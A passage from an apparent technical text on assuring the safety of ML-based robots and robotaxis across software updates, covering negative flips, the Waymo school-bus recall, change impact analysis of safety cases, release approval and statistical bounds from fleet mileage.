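The negative flip rate is 200/10,000, or 2%. The positive flip rate is 3%, and the difference between the two is the one-point gain in accuracy. The same gain could have come from 100 corrections and no new errors, or from 500 corrections and 400 new errors. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy, although one produces negative flips in one case out of ten and the other in three out of ten.

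*Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) defines a related measure, backward compatibility, as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps. In the example, the denominator, which is easy to get wrong, is the 9,500 answers the old model got right. The new model keeps 9,300 of these, or 97.9%, so it has lost 2.1% of the old one's correct answers.

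Yan and colleagues also compare the number of flips with the number expected if the two models made their errors independently. The new version would then be wrong on 4% of the 9,500 cases that the old one got right, or 380. The actual 200 flips are 53% of that. This ratio, which they call the relative negative flip rate, allows a fairer comparison between models with different error rates.

Which cases make up the 200 matters a great deal for a safety case. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 images show people in wheelchairs, and that the old version got 475 of them right. If 120 of the new errors but only five of the corrections fall in this group, the new version gets 360 right. Accuracy for people in wheelchairs drops from 95% to 72%, even though overall accuracy rises. Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately on such slices of the data, but this works only for groups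 that someone has thought to label.

#### Flips when nothing has changed

New errors appear even when engineers retrain the same model on the same data. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier whose training differed only in its random starting point. The copies sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories. Each copy was right 78.3% of the time, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images. If the first copy was right and the second wrong in half of those cases, replacing the first with the second would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images, a measure called the negative flip rate.

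This happens because training can end at many solutions with about the same number of errors, and each run reaches a different one, with errors on different images. The table shows the researchers' measurements for several ordinary kinds of update on ImageNet, with no attempt to prevent flips.

| Update | Error rate, old → new | Negative flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, trained again | 30.2% → 30.3% | 6.4% |
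| Larger model | 30.2% → 25.9% | 4.9% |
| Twice as many training images per category | 28.6% → 23.7% | 4.0% |
| Twice as many categories | 19.3% → 23.7% | 8.1% |

The larger model reduced the error rate by more than four points, but on almost one image in twenty it was wrong where the smaller model had been right. Two models that started from the same pretrained parameters still had a negative flip rate of 7.8% on a collection of wildlife photographs, meaning the new model got that share of images wrong after the old one had got them right.

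The robot's detector would have a negative flip rate far below these percentages, because new errors can't exceed a model's total errors. Release 3.2 detected a person late or not at all in 4 of 10,000 recorded encounters. If release 3.3 fails in 3 of them, its negative flip rate is at most 0.03%. But all three failures could be new, and they could all involve small children. Release 3.3 would still meet the detection sub-claim, which allows one failure in 1,000 encounters. Whether the supplier should release it depends on the approval criteria and can't be decided by comparing the two failure counts.

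Yan and colleagues tried to predict which images would flip by estimating how uncertain the models were about each one. Negative flips tended to have higher uncertainty than other images, but the two groups overlapped too much to separate.

People who know the old version well may also be unprepared for new errors. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) gives the example of doctors who are used to a diagnostic model. An updated model may be more accurate overall but fail in cases where they have learned to rely on it. Deliberate attempts to fix a model can create many such regressions, according to the same study.

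### Reducing flips, and the price

One approach is to train the new model to imitate the old one wherever the old one was right. Ordinary distillation penalises the new model for any difference between its outputs and the old model's, so the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. Focal distillation, a variant by Yan and colleagues, gives this penalty a weight of α on every training image and adds β to the weight on images the old model classified correctly. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty is six times as heavy on those images as on the rest.

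When researchers trained the same model twice, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. The method's weights must be chosen carefully, because with β = 20 both rates were higher than without focal distillation.

Preventing new errors can reduce accuracy much more when the update would have brought a large improvement. In one test, the new model was larger than the old one and had more training data. Focal distillation reduced the negative flip rate from 3.56% to 2.34%, but the new model's error rate was 28.6% instead of 23.8%. In 10,000 images, that means about 120 fewer new errors but 475 more errors in total. A supplier might accept this if other software depended heavily on the old model's correct answers. It would usually be a bad choice for a person detector, because someone the robot fails to detect is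 in danger whether or not the previous release would have detected them.

Ensembles avoid that trade-off by averaging the outputs of several separately trained models, so that random differences between training runs partly cancel out. With 16 models in both the old and the new ensemble, the negative flip rate was 1.70%, and the ensembles were also more accurate than single models. However, the system has to run 16 models on every image, which Yan and colleagues considered impractical for large-scale use. On a delivery robot, the extra computation would also use more battery power.

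More recent methods need extra computation during training instead of during operation. One, ELODI, trains a single model to imitate an ensemble. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) compared ELODI with their own method on updates that double the number of categories. Adding categories narrows the margin by which a model recognises the old ones, as when a model that has learned to recognise cats also has to recognise dogs.

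One method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training. To overcome the bonus, the model has to learn stronger evidence for the old categories, and it keeps that advantage when engineers remove the bonus after training. Used alone, this technique makes the model worse at the new categories, so the method also trains the model to imitate the correct answers of both the old model and a new model trained in the ordinary way on all the categories.

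On ImageNet this reduced the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09%, compared with 7.61% for ELODI, and barely changed the overall error rate. The supplier has to train one extra model and find a suitable bonus for each dataset. That requires less training than the eight new models ELODI used, but the updated model still gets about six images in a hundred wrong that the old model got right.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions two further approaches. One approach adds a limit on the negative flip rate, even zero, as a constraint in training, although the method the paper describes then relaxes that limit to make training feasible. The other keeps the old model in service alongside the new one and chooses between their answers case by case, so the supplier has to run and maintain both models.

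#### Finding flips cheaply

Comparing two releases can take fewer labels than measuring either one alone. When the old and new models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case cannot affect the difference between their error rates. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), the two models agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases in realistic updates, and only the disagreements need labels.

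If each answer in the example of 10,000 cases is yes or no, the two versions disagree only on the 300 corrections and the 200 new errors. Labelling those 500 cases at 30 seconds each takes about four hours, compared with 83 hours for the full set. A small supplier could do that for every release.

The method saves work by skipping the 9,500 cases where the two versions agree, but in 200 of those both are wrong. If releases 3.2 and 3.3 both overlook crouching pedestrians, they agree, and nobody looks at the images. So the method can show that a release is no worse than its predecessor, but the new release may still be unsafe if the predecessor was.

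Automated screening can catch other kinds of faulty update, such as a component that requests more permissions than before. In a test described in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), screening stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 good ones. Later checks would have had to catch the other six faulty upgrades.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, which are flashing red lights and a stop arm (a sign that folds out from the side of the bus). In September 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis began to drive on too soon. The company explained the fault in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

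After a Waymo software update, cars yielding to a school bus sometimes moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The update, released on 20 August 2025 and deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a yielding car sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved out of the way. The software already had features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses, but according to Waymo those features had not caused this behaviour before.

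The filing does not specify whether the prediction method or the older features used trained models, but the fault has the same structure as the robot's braking problem. A feature that had worked with one set of predictions behaved differently with another. The new method may well have predicted traffic better in general, and testing its predictions alone would not necessarily have exposed the fault, which appeared when the whole car encountered a stopped school bus.

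#### From the first event to the recall

The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, and nobody issued a citation.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident, which the agency learned about from a media report. Waymo's filing gives no location for its first event, so that event may or may not be the Atlanta incident. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

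In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses at a higher rate, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue it as a hotfix. After validating the software, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then eight weeks had passed since the first known event, enough time for the fleet to drive about 16 million miles.

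On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board considered the problem again, along with data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall, which the company filed on 10 December. The recall put the fault and its remedy on the public record but required no further work on the 3,067 vehicles it covered, because they all already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November.

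The school district in Austin, Texas, did not believe Waymo's hotfix had worked. Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district counted five more school-bus violations by 20 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may still have been running the old release, since the rollout didn't finish until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school.

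The regulator took up the demand on 24 November, when Topka (2025) emailed Waymo *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether the company had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept the cars running. It believed the update had made them better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

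Human drivers in Austin often pass stopped school buses illegally. The city's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and the district had attributed 24 violations to Waymo by mid-January. These counts can't be compared directly because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group encountered a stopped school bus.

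In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. Its transportation director said that two or three more violations followed the test. Waymo responded more cautiously to some later faults. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits in April 2026 while still developing a remedy for cars that drove into flooded roads. A later NHTSA letter describes a similar restriction on freeway driving after a fault involving closed construction zones.

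#### The incident of 12 January

The best-documented incident after the hotfix happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a road with no central divider. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus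 with the stop arms still extended. One more car followed it, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one that involved a bus on a special-needs route two days later.

#### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported that every affected car had the new software (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

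Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential. By mid-November NHTSA had made no finding about the remedy.

### Did the remedy work?

A majority of incidents after the fix sounds like proof that it failed, but there are other ways to arrive at the same count.

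If the fix failed, some cars with the new software were still moving off because they calculated that they were blocking the bus. Waymo should be able to settle this, since it owns all the cars and can examine the calculations behind each incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the details an investigator would need to identify the cause: the exact software version in each case, an explanation of the car's decision, and video of any remote assistance.

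The fix may also have worked while something else caused the same outcome, as seems to have happened in the January incident. In the NTSB's account, the car stopped, waited and moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer. A software change that stops cars from making way for buses would not have prevented that. The other incidents may have had different causes, though, and investigators may still find that the software contributed to this one, for example by referring the question to a person when it should already have recognised the signals.

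How much this distinction matters depends on the claim. Waymo described the remedy as software that does not prioritize making way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. The January incident is compatible with that description. But a safety case would need the broader claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses, including when people advise them. The incident is evidence against that claim whatever caused it, and an indicator that counted only the original software fault would have missed it.

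Finally, incidents may have become more likely to be counted. The investigation, the press coverage and the dispute with the district all gave people reasons to look for them. NHTSA also asked Waymo to report a wide range of events, including passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm. Better cameras are an unlikely explanation in Austin, because the district had fitted them to all 519 of its buses in 2024, well before the faulty release. However, an incident on camera is counted only if someone reviews the footage and notices that the car is a Waymo.

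The length of the two periods matters as well. Suppose, for illustration, that NHTSA had counted 50 incidents, 20 before the rollout ended and 30 after. The first 20 would have occurred over about eight weeks, or 2.5 a week, and the other 30 over perhaps 35 weeks of school, or less than one a week. So 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two thirds. The fleet also drove more miles a week as the year went on, so the rate per mile would have fallen even more.

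NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, it can calculate the rate of incidents per encounter before and after the fix. Waymo or the agency could also search the recordings from both periods with the same method, instead of relying on complaints, to rule out a change in reporting. Even if the rate fell sharply, the fix was incomplete if the original fault caused any of the later incidents.

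Waymo's statement about citations is relevant, but it is only indirect evidence about incidents. The company's filing listed 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November would have brought about 34, so a total of zero is very unlikely to be luck. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and decide to issue one, so incidents may have occurred without citations. If the cars did improve in the spring, a later change may be the reason. The November release also contained other changes to behaviour around school buses besides the correction, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them achieved.

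NHTSA has asked a similar question about Tesla. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks that keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2024 the agency opened a recall query because cars with the update were still crashing. Tesla's remedy is harder to evaluate than Waymo's because it depends on the driver. Part of it took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse that part. A crash after the update could therefore mean that the new checks were too weak, that the driver had never turned them on, or that inattention played no role. Tesla also does not own its customers' cars, so it cannot decide, as Waymo can, that every car will run the full remedy.

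## Deciding which evidence an update invalidates

Every remedy is an update that changes the tested system, so before installing one, a supplier has to work out how much of its safety case still applies. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima), a review of research published from 2000 to 2020, reports that both UL 4600 and ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, describe a two-step process for this. Engineers first carry out a change impact analysis, which identifies the claims and evidence that the change affects. They then repair the argument, for instance by repeating tests, rewording claims or adding new ones.

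A change affects some parts of a safety case directly and others indirectly. A new detector makes the old detection results out of date, which leaves the detection sub-claim without support and weakens the top claim. Cârlan and colleagues also distinguish the parts that an analysis flags from those that the change actually invalidates. Flagging too many parts wastes testing time, and flagging too few keeps a claim in the safety case after it has lost its evidence.

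### Retraining the robot's detector

To fix the crouching fault, the delivery robot's supplier adds 2,000 pictures of crouching people to the training data and retrains the person detector, producing release 3.3. The program code, brakes, load limit and district stay the same.

In the table, "untouched" means that a part of the safety case applies to release 3.3 without changes. "Recheck" means that the part may still hold but someone has to check, and "void" means that it describes release 3.2 and cannot support a claim about 3.3.

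| Part of the safety case | Mark | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection results for 10,000 encounters | Void | The old detector produced them |
| Recordings of those encounters | Recheck | They show real pavements, but nobody crouches in them, and any that the supplier used for retraining are no longer a fair test |
| Detection sub-claim | Recheck | Its evidence is void |
| 300 braking tests | Untouched | A technician triggered the brakes, so the detector played no part |
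| Stopping sub-claim | Untouched | The brakes, speed and load are the same |
| 50,000 simulated crossings | Untouched | The simulator supplied people's positions directly, without the detector |
| 400 supervised crossings | Recheck | The whole robot took part, including the old detector |
| Check of the map | Untouched | The map is the same |
| Crossing sub-claim | Recheck | Some of its evidence needs rechecking |
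| Assumptions about pavement speeds and loads | Untouched | The by-law and the loading rules are the same |
| Calculation that 5.7 m is less than 6 m | Recheck | It holds only if the new detector is as fast as the old one |
| Top claim | Recheck | It names release 3.2 and depends on all three sub-claims |

Several of these marks depend on how the supplier ran the tests. If each braking test had begun with a dummy moving into the robot's path, the old detector would have triggered the brakes, and those results would need rechecking too. The calculation is easy to overlook because it doesn't mention the detector's speed. But the margin is only about 0.3 metres, and the robot and a runner approach each other at 4.4 metres per second, so an extra tenth of a second of processing would use up that margin.

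The supplier also can't void only the results for crouching people. Because of entanglement, retraining puts all the detector's results in doubt, so the only place to look for a boundary is the detector's output. If the same network also recognised the crossing signals, retraining it would put more of the crossing evidence in doubt.

The supplier uses the marks to decide what to redo. It replays the recordings through release 3.3, adds new recordings of people crouching, kneeling and sitting, measures the processing time and repeats some of the supervised crossings. If the results are good enough, it rewords the top claim to name release 3.3. The braking tests and the simulated crossings remain valid, and the analysis is worthwhile because the supplier doesn't have to repeat them.

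### Why the analysis is slow in practice

The robot's fragment fits in a table, but a real safety case typically refers to hundreds of other documents and test results, and these keep changing. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) collected 97 responses from practitioners in 28 countries for *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*. They note that most safety standards require impact analysis but give only general guidance on how to do it. Cârlan and colleagues likewise found no standard in any field that explains concrete techniques for maintaining a safety case.

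In the survey, 56% of respondents said they analysed the effects of changes to safety cases entirely by hand, for example by reading documents and asking colleagues. The share was 68% for changes to assumptions and operating conditions, and 32% for changes to source code. Half the respondents had found tool support insufficient in most or all of their projects.

About 29% of respondents said that changes had affected their safety cases in few projects or none. Some may have written the safety case late, after the design had settled, but de la Vara and colleagues suspect that many practitioners don't adequately manage changes to their safety cases.

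#### The figure of 50–100 hours

Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, cite an estimate that engineers spend 50–100 hours a year on impact analysis. It comes from Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, who interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India, all at one company that makes industrial control systems. The estimate assumes one analysis a week, taking one to two hours. Each analysis covers everything a software change affects, including code and user manuals, so only part of the time is spent on the safety case.

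The interviews support a wide range of figures. The engineers' estimates of how long an average analysis takes ranged from five minutes to two days, and seven of the twelve answers the paper lists were four hours or more. Four to six hours every week would come to 200–300 hours a year. But one senior engineer thought a typical developer analysed about 20 bug fixes a year, which at four hours each comes to 80 hours. The engineers also disagreed about where understanding a fault ends and analysing the change begins. So 50–100 hours is a rough estimate for one company ten years ago.

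The interviews are more useful for explaining why the work is hard. The engineers found it easier to identify affected code than affected requirements, documents and tests. One was unsure his own answers were right and had no way to check them. Motivation was the general problem they mentioned most often, and one called some of the analyses "just worthless stuff, done for the process". Senior engineers tended to consider the work more important, having seen many fixes introduce bugs.

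Frequent software updates make manual analysis harder to sustain. *DevOps Safety*, a position paper by Cassel, Beckman and fellow engineers from Scania, Magna, Einride and other organisations, estimates that combining frequent updates with traditional assurance would mean lead times of many months at best and years at worst.

### Contracts and modular safety cases

Engineers can reduce this work by recording in advance what each component guarantees and the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. This record is called a contract, or a safety contract if the guarantee relates to a hazard. In *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, Jaradat and Bate give the example of a software task that takes at most 10 milliseconds, provided that it is compiled with a certain compiler, runs on a certain processor with its caches disabled, and is not interrupted. If someone changes the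 compiler, the contract shows that the timing needs to be checked again.

A contract could have prevented the robot's braking problem. The detector reported people as half a metre closer than they were, and engineers adjusted the braking code to compensate. If they had recorded that error in a contract as an assumption of the braking code, correcting the detector would have violated the contract before the robot began stopping closer to people.

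Jaradat and Bate also calculate how much a component can worsen before a safety claim fails. Suppose the robot's brakes are allowed to fail in at most 10 of every million stops. The motor fails in 4 and its controller in 1, for a total of 5. The motor's failure rate alone could rise to 9, an increase of 125%, or the controller's alone could rise to 6, an increase of 500%. The claim is therefore more sensitive to the motor, so the engineers write the motor's contract first. A replacement motor that fails in 7 stops per million would bring the total to 8, and the claim would still hold.

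This calculation suits hardware with known failure rates, and Cârlan and colleagues consider it limited to hardware. A detector has no fixed failure rate, because its errors depend on who is in front of it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose contracts for trained components that list conditions such as sensor quality and weather, and properties such as uncertainty limits. They stress that a contract alone guarantees nothing, and that engineers have to revise it as the model and its training data change. For the robot, a contract would show what to test after retraining, but the supplier would still have to run the tests.

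Jaradat and Bate acknowledge that nobody can prove a set of contracts complete, that recording every dependency would produce too many to manage, and that engineers can't predict every change they will want to make, especially to software.

*Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, describes an Industrial Avionics Working Group process for modular safety cases. Each block of software has its own module of the safety argument, and contracts link what one block needs to what another guarantees. If a change stays within its block and the guarantees still hold, engineers ideally have to repair only one module.

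This approach has one of the better records on real systems. The working group refined it through large-scale trials, and Jaradat and colleagues applied its main steps to the system that estimates fuel levels in Scania trucks. It depends on engineers anticipating likely changes and drawing the boundaries to suit them. For a trained model, the smallest possible block is usually the whole model, so when a detector is retrained, modules can keep the braking argument valid but can't preserve any of the detector's own results.

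Jaradat and colleagues add a simple check for outdated evidence. Engineers label each test result with the versions of everything that went into it, and a program searches for results labelled with an old version. It would find the robot's 10,000 detection results immediately, because they are labelled "detector 3.2". It can also follow chains, such as a reliability test that feeds one hazard analysis, which then feeds another.

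A version label does not show whether the system around the software has changed. The Ariane 5 rocket crashed about 40 seconds after take-off in 1996 because navigation software reused from Ariane 4 failed while converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. Engineers had assumed that code which worked on the old rocket would suit the new one. The version label on the old test results would have been correct, but the engineers were wrong to apply those results to a different rocket.

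### Automatic checks against engineering models

Other methods link the safety case to the engineers' diagrams of the system, so that a program can trace the effects of a change. Kokaly and colleagues give their program the old and new diagrams, a list of what changed, and the links from each component to the claims and evidence that mention it. The program finds every component the change might affect. It marks claims and evidence for revision if they mention a changed or deleted component, and for rechecking if they mention a component the change might affect. It then extends the rechecks from evidence to the claims it supports, and from those claims to the conclusions they support.

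In one example, a car's sliding door should move only at 15 km/h or less, and a redundant switch cuts its power at higher speeds. When engineers remove the switch, the program marks eight parts of the safety case for revision and four for rechecking. Each revision counts as two units of effort, plus extra for each component name in a claim, and each recheck counts as one, for a total of 48 units. If the links point to the words "redundant switch" rather than to the whole claim, the total falls to 28. These units are illustrative and don't translate into hours.

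The method tends to flag too much, but in principle it misses nothing that the links and diagrams cover. Someone therefore has to create and maintain complete links, which engineers may not want to do. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis*, a 2017 interview study, found that some engineers consider such links of little use and prefer more flexible support.

Cârlan and colleagues found 26 methods of maintaining safety cases with some automation. Fifteen of them identify only the parts that a change affects directly, and most raise false alarms. None handles changes in assumptions about the environment. For example, if the city allows scooters on the pavement, engineers have to check by hand every argument that relies on the old speed limit. Practitioners in the survey were most likely to analyse this kind of change manually.

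Newer methods also raise false alarms. According to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), one still relies on people to remove them, while another works only with a particular template for machine-learning components. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software from the British company Wayve, may be the most ambitious recent application to a self-driving system. Its safety case can have more than 150 parts, and the framework generates the diagrams of the argument from spreadsheets. This makes the documents faster to rewrite, but engineers still have to assess how each update affects safety.

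### Safety cases that update during operation

In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which use data from the running system to update confidence in the argument. If the robot began detecting people later than expected, confidence in the detection sub-claim would fall, and so would confidence in every claim that depends on it. According to Cârlan and colleagues, the proposal is one of only two in their review that measure the size of an effect, but they found no tool for it, no example of its use and no details of how to calculate the confidence. Most other methods that update a safety case during operation handle only changes to a system's settings.

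Later work, usually called continuous assurance, extends the idea to software updates. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) requires that a deployed vehicle always have a valid safety argument. When a safety performance indicator is violated, engineers would revise the argument before the risk becomes unreasonable. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* gives each claim an estimated cost of renewing its evidence. After a change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use the cost and the danger to decide which to repair first.

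The researchers have so far built only the design phase of that framework, which they demonstrated on an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store. When the results of certain mathematical checks change, their software rewrites the matching part of the argument. The phases for operation and later updates are still plans, as is the proposal by Cassel and colleagues to generate a complete safety case with every release. Work on driving is more practical and includes a case study by Kodama and colleagues of continuous assurance for Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within their operational design domain. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists this case study among earlier work.

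Rewriting an argument automatically is also risky because a program can insert the new test results and mark the claim as supported without anyone looking at which people the robot failed to detect.

### How a supplier approves a release

Once the supplier knows which evidence to replace, it can gather the new evidence in stages, starting with those that put nobody at risk. Regression tests run the new release on cases the old one has already faced. For the robot, these are the recorded encounters, and engineers look at every person whom release 3.2 detected in time but 3.3 did not. But the people in the recordings don't react to anything the new release does. Simulation can include their reactions, but only as realistically as somebody has programmed them.

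The supplier can then run the new release in shadow mode, where release 3.2 drives the robot while 3.3 receives the same camera images and records what it would have done. This tests the new detector on current streets, including conditions that nobody thought to record. It can't show how events would have unfolded with 3.3 in control. For example, if 3.3 would have stopped where 3.2 kept going, the test can't show whether a cyclist behind would have hit the stationary robot.

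In a staged rollout, the supplier lets the new release control a few robots before installing it on the rest. A trial on two robots in a quiet street will reveal a serious fault within days, but probably not a slightly higher rate of rare errors. A staged rollout limits the harm only if someone watches those robots closely and can quickly restore the old release.

#### Waymo's twelve criteria

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo, their employer, decides whether a release is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company does this kind of review before safety-relevant software updates and before entering a new area or introducing a new type of vehicle.

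| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
| --- | --- |
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the safeguards |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that has not |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others cause, compared with a reference model of good driving |
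| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| 6. Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or delays others |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in tests and on the road |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
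| 9. High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every relevant bug, judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| 11. Risk management | Whether the company resolves risks above "very low" on time |
| 12. Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new dangers and can lead to a partial or complete suspension of service |

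The comparison with earlier releases is part of the fifth criterion. Waymo combines real collisions and near-collisions with simulations of how they might have gone, predicts a collision rate for the new release and looks for regressions. Reviewers also receive a "hillclimbing report", which compares many other measures from one release to the next. This report informs the decision but isn't a formal criterion.

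The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to the company's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a gradual rollout, a limit on the fleet's mileage or less driving in a city where the software is less proven. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event has blocked a release or restricted one already in service.

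The paper gives no numerical targets. It mentions minimum passing scores and target rates without stating them, and in one place prints "X%" in place of a number. Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. Waymo sets its targets before each review, which makes it harder to relax them for a disappointing release. But without the numbers, an outsider can't tell how much worse than its predecessor a release could be on one criterion and still pass. The final decision is also a qualitative judgement of the twelve results, so two careful boards could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

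### The urgent patch

While the supplier tests a fix, the robots keep operating with the known fault. Suppose they bump into a crouching person about once a week, and fully re-validating release 3.3 would take six weeks. The supplier could instead run only the most relevant tests and release it after three days.

Waiting would lead to about six more people being bumped, and the quick release to less than one from the old fault. But the quick release might contain a new fault. If there is a one in five chance of a fault that causes one bump a day for ten days before anyone finds it, that adds two expected bumps. On these numbers, releasing early is better unless the chance of a new fault is above about 56%, even if full re-validation would catch every such fault. A more serious fault would change the answer. If release 3.3 occasionally rolled into traffic, a single event could outweigh all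 the bumps the release prevented.

The main argument for waiting is that the supplier understands the old fault and can estimate how much harm it does. Staff can warn people about it or keep the robots away from places where people often crouch, such as playgrounds. A hurried fix to a trained model may create a new fault anywhere in the model's behaviour, and nobody can plan around a fault they don't know about. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical AI systems, warns against assuming that evidence from one configuration is still valid after a material change. Frequent exceptions also weaken the approval process, because almost any fix can seem urgent to the people waiting for it.

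Those who favour speed can reply that delay also hurts people, and that the supplier knows about this harm. Full re-validation misses some faults, so its last weeks may prevent little harm. A staged rollout, close monitoring and a quick way to restore the old release can limit the damage from a new fault.

Impact analysis can help the supplier choose between fixes. Instead of retraining the detector, the supplier could add a rule that stops the robot whenever the laser scanner finds anything taller than 30 cm in its path. The detector would stay the same, so its 10,000 results would remain valid for the people they cover, and so would the braking tests. The supplier would have to test the rule and recheck the crossings, because the robot might stop in the road for a windblown cardboard box. That might take a week, and the rule's effects are much easier to predict than those of retraining.

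It is therefore usually better to release a narrow fix quickly and in stages, as Waymo did with its school-bus hotfix, and to suspend the affected service if only a broad fix is available. The supplier can then re-validate the retrained detector at normal speed and remove the rule. However, once the robots have stopped bumping into people, the supplier may be tempted to save money by skipping the six weeks of testing and leaving the rule in place indefinitely.

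## How much test evidence carries over to a new version

A robotaxi company's most expensive evidence is usually its fleet's driving record, and every update raises doubt about whether that record still applies. The delivery robot's supplier can replay 10,000 recorded encounters through a new detector, but nobody can do the same with a hundred million miles of traffic, because other people react to what the car does. If each release has to start its own record, a company that updates its software every few months will never have a record long enough to support a claim about rare accidents.

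### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a release has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, engineers set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

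If a system drives n miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. For example, three million miles without a failure support a rate below about one per million miles. If the true rate were higher, the chance of driving that far without a failure would be less than 5%.

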